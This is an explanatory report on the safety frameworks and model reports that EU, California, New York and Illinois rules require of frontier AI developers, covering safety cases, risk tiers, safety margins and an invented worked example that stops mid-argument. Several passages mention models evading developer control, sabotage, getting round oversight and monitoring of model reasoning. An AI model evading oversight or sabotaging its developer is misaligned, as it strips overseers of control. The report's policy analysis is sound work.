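# The safety documents that law requires of frontier AI developers

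## Safety cases and the laws that borrow from them

Since 2025, the European Union, California and New York have adopted rules that require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to explain in writing how they assess and limit their models' severe risks. The European rules resemble the safety case, a practice from nuclear power and aviation in which anyone who wants to operate a dangerous system must first argue that it is safe enough. The American laws require developers to publish more than the European rules do, but with less argument that their models are safe.

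All of them rely on two kinds of document. One describes how the company as a whole handles severe risk. It is called the Safety and Security Framework in the EU ("EU Framework" below) and the frontier AI framework in the American laws. The other covers a single model around the time of its release. In the EU this is the Model Report, which goes to the regulator. In California and New York it is the transparency report, which the developer must publish.

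### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice has since spread to car making, healthcare and high-rise building safety, among other fields.

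In a safety case for an aircraft propeller, the *claim* might be that a bird strike will not make the propeller fail in a way that endangers the aircraft. The *context* limits the claim to this propeller, on this type of aircraft, at certain speeds and with birds up to a certain weight. The *evidence* would include calculations of blade strength and results from tests in which engineers fired birds at the blades. This evidence does not establish the claim without an *argument* that the tested speeds and weights cover what the aircraft will meet in service, and that propellers off the production line will behave like the one tested.

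A *defeater* is a fact or doubt that, if true, would undermine a step in that argument. Suppose the tests used one small bird at a time, but the aircraft will fly from airports that attract flocks of geese. The test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim. The engineers must test again, change the design or make a weaker claim.

Writers of safety cases can easily leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template for AI safety cases in which evidence is offered directly for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect the two. A reader of such a document can check that the tests took place, but the document gives no reason to believe they were the right tests.

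A checklist records whether someone carried out prescribed steps, and a data sheet lists a product's properties. Either can be complete and accurate without establishing whether the product is safe enough. In a safety case, the company has to answer that question and show its reasoning, which gives critics specific claims to dispute. The difference also reflects two styles of regulation. Under prescriptive rules, the regulator decides in advance what is sufficient, and the company shows that it complied. Safety cases belong to goal-setting regulation, where the regulator sets the goal and the company must argue that its particular system meets it.

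AI researchers took up safety cases in earnest in 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written them into their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, think AI safety cases leave out much of the original method. Engineers in that tradition start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to start with a finished model, look for dangerous behaviour, and argue that the model is safe because they found none. The objection also applies to some extent to the new laws, because the documents they require for each model are all due around its release.

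Engineers also speak of "paper safety", when a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made, which is how the method usually goes wrong. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a similar complaint about AI, arguing that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is a good answer when engineers write the case as they build, but a weaker one when a company drafts it in the weeks before a launch it has already planned.

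### The European Union's binding duty and voluntary code

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers many kinds of AI. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models concern *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, such as damage to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A developer may try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold in July 2025.

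Article 55 of the Act requires the developers of such models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack and physical intrusion. As CSET observes, the article leaves open what assessing and mitigating a systemic risk means in practice. It does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk may remain.

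Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in such details. The Commission published the one for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk, and "the Code" below means that chapter. Under the Code, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. They must set their criteria for acceptable risk beforehand, and may release a model only if every systemic risk meets them. Developers must then justify in detail, in the Model Report, their judgement that the risks are acceptable. This requirement is the closest the Code comes to a safety case.

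Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta said at the outset that it would not sign. The four duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a developer signs. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other developers must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. CSET expects the Code to indicate, even for those developers, the depth and rigour that regulators will look for.

Article 55 of the Act gives a "presumption of conformity" to developers that follow European harmonised standards, meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, developers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance. CSET describes the presumption as a benefit of signing the Code, but the Act's wording is narrower. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board,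 which represents the member states, endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Signing therefore gives a developer a recognised way to comply, but the developer must still follow the Code.

The duties took effect in stages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date on. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. In December 2026, the rules are therefore fully enforceable for a new model, while the developer of a model from early 2025 still has some months to comply.

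### How California came to rely on disclosure

California's law followed a failed attempt at a stronger one. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), Newsom was concerned that the bill was too broad and took too little account of actual risk. CCIA is a technology trade association with a stake in the legislation, and it also opposed the successor bill unless amended. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047's threshold feared that without a way to add other measures as the technology changed, the bill would come to cover routine models and miss small, efficiently trained ones with dangerous capabilities.

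After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which delivered its final report in June 2025. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and Wiener rewrote a pending bill, SB 53, to follow it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists further cuts made before the final vote. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also ended public disclosure of risk assessments for models used internally, leaving confidential summaries for the state. The committee called the result a "very light-touch approach" and noted that the bill set no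 particular standards for the disclosures.

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the law's supporters reasoned that, with Congress deadlocked, California would begin with structured disclosure to gather the evidence that later regulation would need. The Carnegie Endowment found the same shift elsewhere, with state bills after SB 1047 dealing more with transparency and less with liability.

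A developer's duties under the law depend on its training compute and revenue. A *frontier model* is a foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run. A developer becomes a *frontier developer* when it starts training such a model. If the company and its affiliates also had over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a *large frontier developer*. Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework and summarise their risk assessments for each model. Other frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report.

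AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives the definition of *catastrophic risk* on which these duties turn. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

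- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

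These conditions would probably exclude thousands of separate frauds that together cost billions, because no single incident reaches the threshold. California's list also leaves out harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory to the EU's Code must assess. The EU's concept of systemic risk is wider and has no fixed number of victims, but it is harder to apply to borderline cases.

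The fixed thresholds have drawn the same kind of criticism as SB 1047. Brookings reports a worry that companies will keep a model just under 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to stay below the revenue threshold. As a partial remedy, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

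### New York's move towards California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was more demanding when the legislature passed it in June 2025 than it is now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act applies from 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers have no obligations under it yet.

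New York's original act forbade large developers to release any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required an independent audit every year. The amendment removed both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' laws. The loss of the ban matters more for the comparison with safety cases, because a developer would have had to decide whether the risk of each release was reasonable and be ready to defend the answer, which is very close to making a safety case. The amended act, like California's, concentrates on what the developer publishes and reports.

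The definitions changed as well. The first version counted harm to 100 or more people and measured developers by their spending on computing. It also covered models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a frontier model. The amended act adopts California's definitions almost word for word, including the 10^26 threshold, the revenue test and the definition of catastrophic risk. It now covers a distilled model only if that model's own training passes the threshold.

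New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. It also assigns supervision to a new office of the Department of Financial Services, which may write further rules. Cooley finds no similar rulemaking power in California's law, so the two states' requirements may diverge again.

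### Comparable laws elsewhere

Illinois became the third American state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it differs from the other two mainly in requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party. Its thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk match California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties following on 1 January 2028. Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess the developer's internal controls, but does not have to judge whether a model is safe.

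AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) names only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws of this type. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks across these laws and bills. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) reports on a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years.

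Outside the EU and the United States, South Korea has perhaps the nearest equivalent. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of AI systems above a set threshold of training compute to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, and to submit the results to the science ministry. China regulates generative AI differently. Brookings describes a centralised regime in which developers must register algorithms and moderate content, and models that could mobilise public opinion need a security assessment.

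## How developers must set out their risk limits in advance

In the EU, California and New York, the developer sets its own standard for whether a model is safe enough and writes it in its company-wide document. The EU's Code requires measurable limits and a justification for them. The two American laws require only that the developer describe its thresholds, but they make it unlawful for the developer to depart from what it has written.

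### The contents of an EU Framework

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists what an EU Framework must contain in Measure 1.1. The document must describe in general terms how the developer assesses and reduces systemic risk, including measures it has planned but not yet introduced, although several parts must be more specific.

The developer must list and justify its *trigger points*, the moments at which it runs quick extra tests on a model, in addition to the full assessment required before release. The Code suggests tying them to elapsed time, training compute, stages of development, or the granting of access to new users. The quick tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations, but if a result is worrying, the developer may have to test more deeply or begin a full assessment.

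The Framework must also state and justify the developer's criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable. These are mostly *risk tiers*, measurable levels defined mainly by what a model can do. For each tier, the developer describes the safeguards it would need once a model reaches that level. A model that reaches a tier needs stronger safeguards before the developer can call the risk acceptable, but reaching the tier does not in itself forbid release.

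For every risk that has tiers, the developer must then forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may use surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The forecast matters because some safeguards take a long time to build. If a developer expects to reach the next tier in six months but its security work will take a year, the Framework should show the gap.

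Developers must also say whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence their decisions to develop, release or use a model. Test results from independent evaluators do not count for this purpose. The wording allows a developer to answer that nobody outside the company has any influence. Finally, developers must describe how they divide responsibility for systemic risk within the company and how they will update the Framework.

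A developer must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model that falls under the systemic risk rules, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. A company could therefore approve its Framework only two weeks before releasing its first such model. Later models come under the existing Framework.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Risk tiers come from policies that companies had already adopted voluntarily. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies companies had published by December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise lists identifying dangerous capability levels as the first core component of a framework.

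Measure 4.1 of the Code turns this practice into a set of rules. A signatory must define tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, always including the Code's four specified risks, which cover the following:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
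- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The tiers must be measurable, and the developer must define them by capability. It may add other measures, such as the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) or an estimate of the risk. For each risk, at least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. Otherwise a developer whose model had passed the top tier would have no further limit. For risks other than these four, a developer may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

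The developer must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. It must justify how this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. Suppose a company promises to add strong filters once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. It has to explain why a model just below that level is safe without the filters, and why a model above it is safe with them. This explanation is the *argument* of a safety case for the company's models in general. The developer has to make the argument again for each model, in that model's Model Report.

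Tests measure a model's abilities only roughly, so the developer must also apply a *safety margin* when it compares the results with its criteria. The margin must take account of three sources of uncertainty:

- **The source of the risk may change.** A model can become more capable after the assessment, for instance.
- **The assessment may be wrong.** Poor elicitation can make a model look weaker than it is. The Code also mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments.
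- **The safeguards may fail.** Attackers may circumvent, disable or subvert them.

Suppose a company sets a tier at hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours, and its new model can manage five-hour tasks. Suppose also that its previous model gained two hours after launch through better software tools, and that outside testers later got another hour out of it. A similar gain would bring the new model to the limit, so a careful company would put the tier's safeguards in place before release. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but does not specify its size. Another company could choose a margin of half an hour, but it would have to defend that choice.

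### A template for a complete framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a Framework might look like. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer, and anyone may reuse it. The November 2025 version follows the Code and marks the passages that also address California's law. Its sample tiers are much more concrete than the Code. In the table below, *weights* are the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copied them could run the model.

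| Risk | METR's sample tier | Some of the safeguards it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence, tier 1 | Succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours | Security that stops most attackers from stealing the weights; identity checks for users who want advanced hacking capabilities |
| Cyber offence, tier 2 | The same, for challenges of 40 hours | Security against sophisticated state attackers; background checks on users; advance notice to government cybersecurity agencies |
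| Chemical and biological weapons | Gives non-experts expert-level guidance that makes them significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill over 100 people | Filtering of training data; thousands of hours of attempted attacks on the safeguards without finding one that works universally |
| Loss of control: AI research | Succeeds half the time at machine learning projects that take experts 40 hours or more, or more than doubles researchers' speed | A safety case, approved by a governance board and an outside organisation, before the company uses the model internally |
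| Loss of control: sabotage | Several possible signs, including 80% success at software tasks longer than eight hours | Automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning; human oversight of high-stakes decisions |
| Harmful manipulation | Left blank | A published ban on manipulative uses; monitoring for large-scale political propaganda |

The template's trigger points are also concrete. The imaginary developer runs its quick tests each time effective training compute doubles, after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools or opens it to new teams. The forecast section is a form with blanks for the dates by which the developer estimates a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing its highest tier so far.

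At both loss-of-control tiers, the template requires safety cases before the company may use the model internally. For the AI research tier, the developer must argue that the model will not sabotage the company or accelerate AI progress unsafely. For the sabotage tier, testers must try to refute the safety cases that claim the company's safeguards are adequate. The Code does not require these steps, and METR notes that it prescribes none of the sample tiers or safeguards and that developers may choose others.

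The gaps in the template show which parts of Measure 4.1 are hard to satisfy. METR offers no tier for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires a measurable one. For weapons, it leaves out radiological devices because they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to get. A developer could give the AI Office those reasons, but the Code lists both among the risks that signatories must address. METR also says that any company whose models have already reached the weapons tier needs a second, higher one, which the template describes only in outline. That applies to the leading developers. METR reports that the makers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all treated those models, as a precaution, as possibly at an equivalent level.

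The Code also requires developers to have a way of judging overall risk but does not prescribe one. The August 2025 version of the template, also by METR, cited as one example a tolerance of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The November version dropped that example and kept a more general one, which multiplies the impact of a harm by its likelihood.

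Between the August and November versions, METR raised the threshold for the AI research tier from eight hours of expert work to 40 and required stricter security at that tier. A real developer that made the same change could keep a model capable of 20 hours of expert work below the tier. The rules on revising frameworks would determine how much the developer had to explain.

METR says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore write something plausible under every heading and still set limits that do not keep its models safe. The Code's main protection against this is the duty to justify the tiers, which works only if someone reads the justification critically.

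### California's ten topics

California asks for a company-wide document on much the same subjects, with fewer conditions. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting thresholds, in several tiers if it wishes, and assessing whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
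3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
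8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running internal governance that makes sure the company carries out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The second topic, thresholds, is the nearest equivalent of the EU's risk tiers. California does not require the thresholds to be measurable, and it does not require any threshold that the developer's models have not yet reached. It also does not require a safety margin or a forecast. The developer has to describe its thresholds but does not have to show that staying within them keeps the risk acceptable.

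The law also does not set a risk limit of its own. Its definition of catastrophic risk, with its figures of 50 people and $1 billion, determines which harms the framework must address, but not how likely such a harm may be before the developer must hold a model back. Two companies could therefore accept very different chances of the same disaster and both describe their approach accurately.

The word "approaches" also allows answers with little detail. On the fifth topic, for example, a developer could write that it decides case by case whether to bring in outside assessors. This would give the public some information, and it appears to satisfy the text.

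California goes further than the EU on internal use. Its fourth and tenth topics cover internal use whether or not the developer ever releases the model. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos writes that the Code does not cover models a company trains and uses only for its own research, because the AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Papadatos calls this a crucial gap and argues that such models are a significant source of the risk of losing control.

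### New York's wording

New York's amended act lists the same ten topics in almost the same words, but the sentence introducing them differs. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the framework "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" each topic. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the frameworks that the two laws require as identical.

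That will probably be right in practice for most companies, since a single detailed document can satisfy both states. But New York's wording gives it more grounds to object to a vague framework. The state could cite "in detail" to object to a one-sentence answer, and "handles" suggests a working practice, while "approaches" could cover a general attitude. Nobody has tested the difference, because the act does not apply yet.

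The supervising office could also widen the gap through its rulemaking power. The act says the office may consider further requirements, including that developers send it their frameworks.

### The duty to keep one's own promises

Both states require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish its framework. The duty to comply is the strongest part of the American rules on frameworks. Under a purely voluntary policy, a company that ignored its own safeguards mainly risked criticism. Now a company breaks the law if it deploys a model above a certain threshold without the protections it committed to in its framework. The state does not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone suffered harm.

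New York's act expressly lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. Both laws also forbid large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Disputes over alleged breaches have to start from the exact words of the framework.

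Companies that sign the EU's Code make a similar promise to carry out the measures in their Frameworks. Signing is voluntary, whereas the American duty applies to every large frontier developer the laws cover.

The American duty can discourage precision, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. xAI's framework, as quoted in METR's comparison of company policies, outlines thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize" to manage risk. It would be hard to show that xAI had failed to comply with that sentence. A rival that commits to a numerical threshold and a named safeguard takes on more legal risk, though its framework is more useful to the public. New York's requirement for detail and the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable both encourage precision, but California's text has no similar requirement.

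### Whether self-chosen limits constrain anyone

All three regimes let developers choose their own thresholds, and the policies that METR compared in December 2025 define dangerous help with weapons in different ways. Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI asked whether a model gave novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asked how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

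These differences could change the result for the same model. Suppose a new model offers help that a rival's product already provides. That help could count in full if it is measured against the tools of 2021, but might not count at all if "uniquely" means that nothing else on the market offers it. Each threshold also depends on a word such as "significantly" or "meaningful", so the developer has to judge at the time of testing whether the model has met the threshold.

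A numerical threshold removes some of that discretion but can lose its connection to harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a review of company policies, found that xAI, which relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, had not tied its thresholds to any specific threat scenario or to particular safeguards. Meta, by contrast, described threat scenarios but withheld the details of how someone might carry them out, for security reasons. METR cautions in its template that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto the capacity for real-world harm. A developer that wants a measurable tier therefore has to argue for the link between the score and the harm, which the Code requires but the American laws do not.

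In other dangerous industries, regulators set the acceptable level of risk. Papadatos's AI Frontiers article gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in every billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Papadatos thinks AI regulation should move towards explicit limits like this, but accepts that they are hard to define for every risk while AI risk management is so new. That seems fair, because aviation authorities can check their limit against decades of flights and accidents, while a regulator that limited the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic would have no comparable record to show whether a developer met the limit.

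Papadatos also makes the best case for letting developers set their own limits. If a company must decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable, it cannot leave the whole question to its own judgment around the time of release. By then it may have spent heavily on the model and promised it to customers, and it has a strong reason to interpret a doubtful test result generously. A limit written a year earlier, even one the company chose itself, is harder to explain away.

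How well a limit constrains a developer depends on when the developer sets it and how precise it is. A developer that has to forecast its progress will have a good idea of what its next model can do, and it could set the next tier just above that level. The tier would be measurable, capability-based and not yet reached, but it would have no effect until the model after that. Under the Code, the developer would still have to justify releasing its next model without stronger safeguards. The California and New York laws would hold the developer to the threshold it had published, but neither requires it to justify that choice of threshold.

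The Code also puts some pressure on developers to set stricter limits, because it requires a Framework to be "state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice that developers accept. A company whose tiers were plainly looser than its rivals' would struggle to meet that standard. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. They could use it to compare their tiers, though no rule obliges them to agree on common ones.

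## How the EU Model Report justifies a release

In the Model Report, a developer applies the criteria in its EU Framework to one model and must justify its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer reaches that conclusion through a cycle of assessment and safeguards that it must complete before putting the model on the market. It does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

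### The cycle of assessment and safeguards

Samwald and colleagues divide the cycle into four steps in Measure 1.2 of the Code. The developer first lists the systemic risks the model could pose, always including the four specified risks. To find others, the developer considers five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and works out which of them the model could cause on a large enough scale. The Code's examples range from major accidents and environmental damage to the concentration of power. For each risk, the developer must also write scenarios of how the harm might happen.

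Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, expects these scenarios to change industry practice considerably. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) observed that almost no company except Meta had published its scenarios, which made their thresholds hard to criticise. For example, an outsider cannot judge a limit on biology test scores without knowing whether the company is worried about a lone novice or a trained team.

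In the second step, analysis, the developer tests the model, gathers background information such as incident records and forecasts, and traces how the model could lead to each harm. It then estimates the probability and severity of each harm. According to Papadatos's article in AI Frontiers, companies had typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. But the same capability can carry very different risks. For example, a model that finds flaws in power-grid software is more dangerous if the general public can use it than if only ten vetted security firms can.

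In the third step, the developer compares its results with the acceptance criteria in its Framework, including the risk tiers, and applies a safety margin. It must decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, so a model could pass on every individual risk and still fail on overall risk.

If the developer does not find the risks acceptable, it adds safeguards in the fourth step and starts again from identification, though it may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. Starting again makes sense because a safeguard can cause new problems. For example, the Code notes that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

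Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed with developing, using or releasing a model only once it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The developer must also act if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. It may have to hold the model back, restrict who can use it, or withdraw it if it is already on the market.

Campos contrasts this rule with Anthropic's policy as of August 2025, which let the company rely on short-term safeguards if a model reached a threshold before the long-term ones were ready. Campos reads the Code as preventing this, but that reading is probably too strict. A developer may still use temporary safeguards if it can justify the conclusion that they make the risk acceptable, but it may not release a model with safeguards it considers inadequate while it works on better ones.

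The justification can be shorter for weaker models. If a company releases a large model and two smaller ones together, as in an example Campos gives, it can focus on the large one and argue that the others are "similarly safe or safer". It must show that the smaller models raise no materially different scenarios, score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences) and have no known features that would materially increase the risk. Such models are exempt from some of the Code's requirements, including outside evaluation before release.

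The comparison is only as good as the reference model. The Code allows a developer to use a model that was on the market before July 2025 as the safe reference, even if that model never went through the cycle. In place of a full assessment, the developer must know the older model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

### The model and its intended behaviour

Measure 7.1 requires the report to explain in general terms how the model works, what it can do, how it tends to behave and what tools it can use. The report must also say how the developer trained the model, on what data, and how the model differs from the developer's other models. It must describe how people use the model or will probably use it, including any part it plays in developing, overseeing or testing AI models. This last item could matter a great deal to the safety argument, because if a company uses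 one model to check another for dangerous behaviour, a fault in the model doing the checking weakens the evidence about the other.

The report must list the versions on the market or in use and explain how their safeguards and risks differ. In the Code, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few safeguards or none. If a company gives selected customers a version with the filters switched off, it must therefore assess that version as well as the public one.

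The developer must then specify how it intends the model to behave. It has to state:

- the principles the model should follow;
- how the model should rank different principles and instructions;
- the topics on which it should refuse to help;
- the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before a user's first message.

Campos regards this as one of the Code's most significant demands, because a company that has stated in advance what its model should do can recognise when the model has failed. The AI Office can also compare the statement with the test results. If a company says its model should refuse to help with pathogens, but its tests show the model helping, the company has a discrepancy to explain.

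### The reasons for proceeding

Measure 7.2 contains the core of the argument. It is important enough that a developer with permission to file its full report late must still supply this part without delay.

The developer must first give "a detailed justification" of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins it used. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was more explicit about the form this should take, and would have required "a clear chain of reasoning" from the developer's evidence to the safety claims behind its decision. A developer can hardly justify a conclusion in detail without such reasoning, but the earlier wording would have made it easier to object to a report that presents test results and a conclusion without explaining how they are connected.

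The second draft also encouraged developers to consider the benefits of releasing a model. The final Measure 7.2 does not mention benefits, and neither do the rules on acceptance criteria in Measure 4.1. Neither measure would support a developer's argument that a model's value to medicine outweighs its risk of misuse.

The developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. These are the *defeaters* of a safety case, and the developer has to write them down in advance even though it has the most reason to overlook them. For example, a company might state that its argument fails if someone finds a reliable way round its filters. If someone later does, the company cannot easily claim that the discovery makes no difference, and it has to update the report.

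Finally, the developer must describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside parties, such as governments, had any input. For independent evaluators, it must explain whether and how their input affected the decision. A company that released a model despite criticism from an evaluator would have to explain what it did with that criticism.

The first draft of the Code went further and would have required developers to send the AI Office the same report they used for their own decision. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, some respondents found this onerous and feared that legal departments would demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The drafters removed the requirement and asked for the reasoning behind the decision instead.

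The objection was serious, since researchers who expect a regulator to read their findings may investigate less. But the change lets a company base its decision on one set of documents and write another for the AI Office, which makes "paper safety" easier. The company's description of how it made the decision offers some protection, although the company also writes that description.

### An invented example

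The company, test and figures in this example are invented, and the Code prescribes no such arithmetic.

A company's Framework includes a biology tier that begins at 60% on a troubleshooting test, in which the model must work out why a laboratory procedure failed. The company chose this skill because it thinks novices who follow published instructions usually get stuck when something goes wrong. The new model scores 44%.

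The company then adds a safety margin in two parts. The first is for incomplete *elicitation*, the effort made in testing to draw out a model's full capability. Outside researchers raised the previous model's score by 10 points after its release, through better prompting and extra training, so the company adds 10 points. It adds another 8 for the gains it expects from tools that other firms will build for the model later. (Tools that the company already plans to offer do not belong in the margin, because the Code requires the tests themselves to reflect them.) The total is:

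44 + 10 + 8 = 62

Since 62% is above the tier's starting point, the company must treat the tier as reached. On the raw score, the model seemed to have 16 points to spare, and the company could have argued that it was not capable enough to be dangerous. Now the company has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. Its Framework accepts the risk at this tier only if the safeguards prevent a novice from getting sustained help with a biological weapon. The argument in the Model Report might run as follows:

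1. The company claims that the risk of a biological attack is acceptable when it offers the model through its own online service, with the safeguards described in the report.
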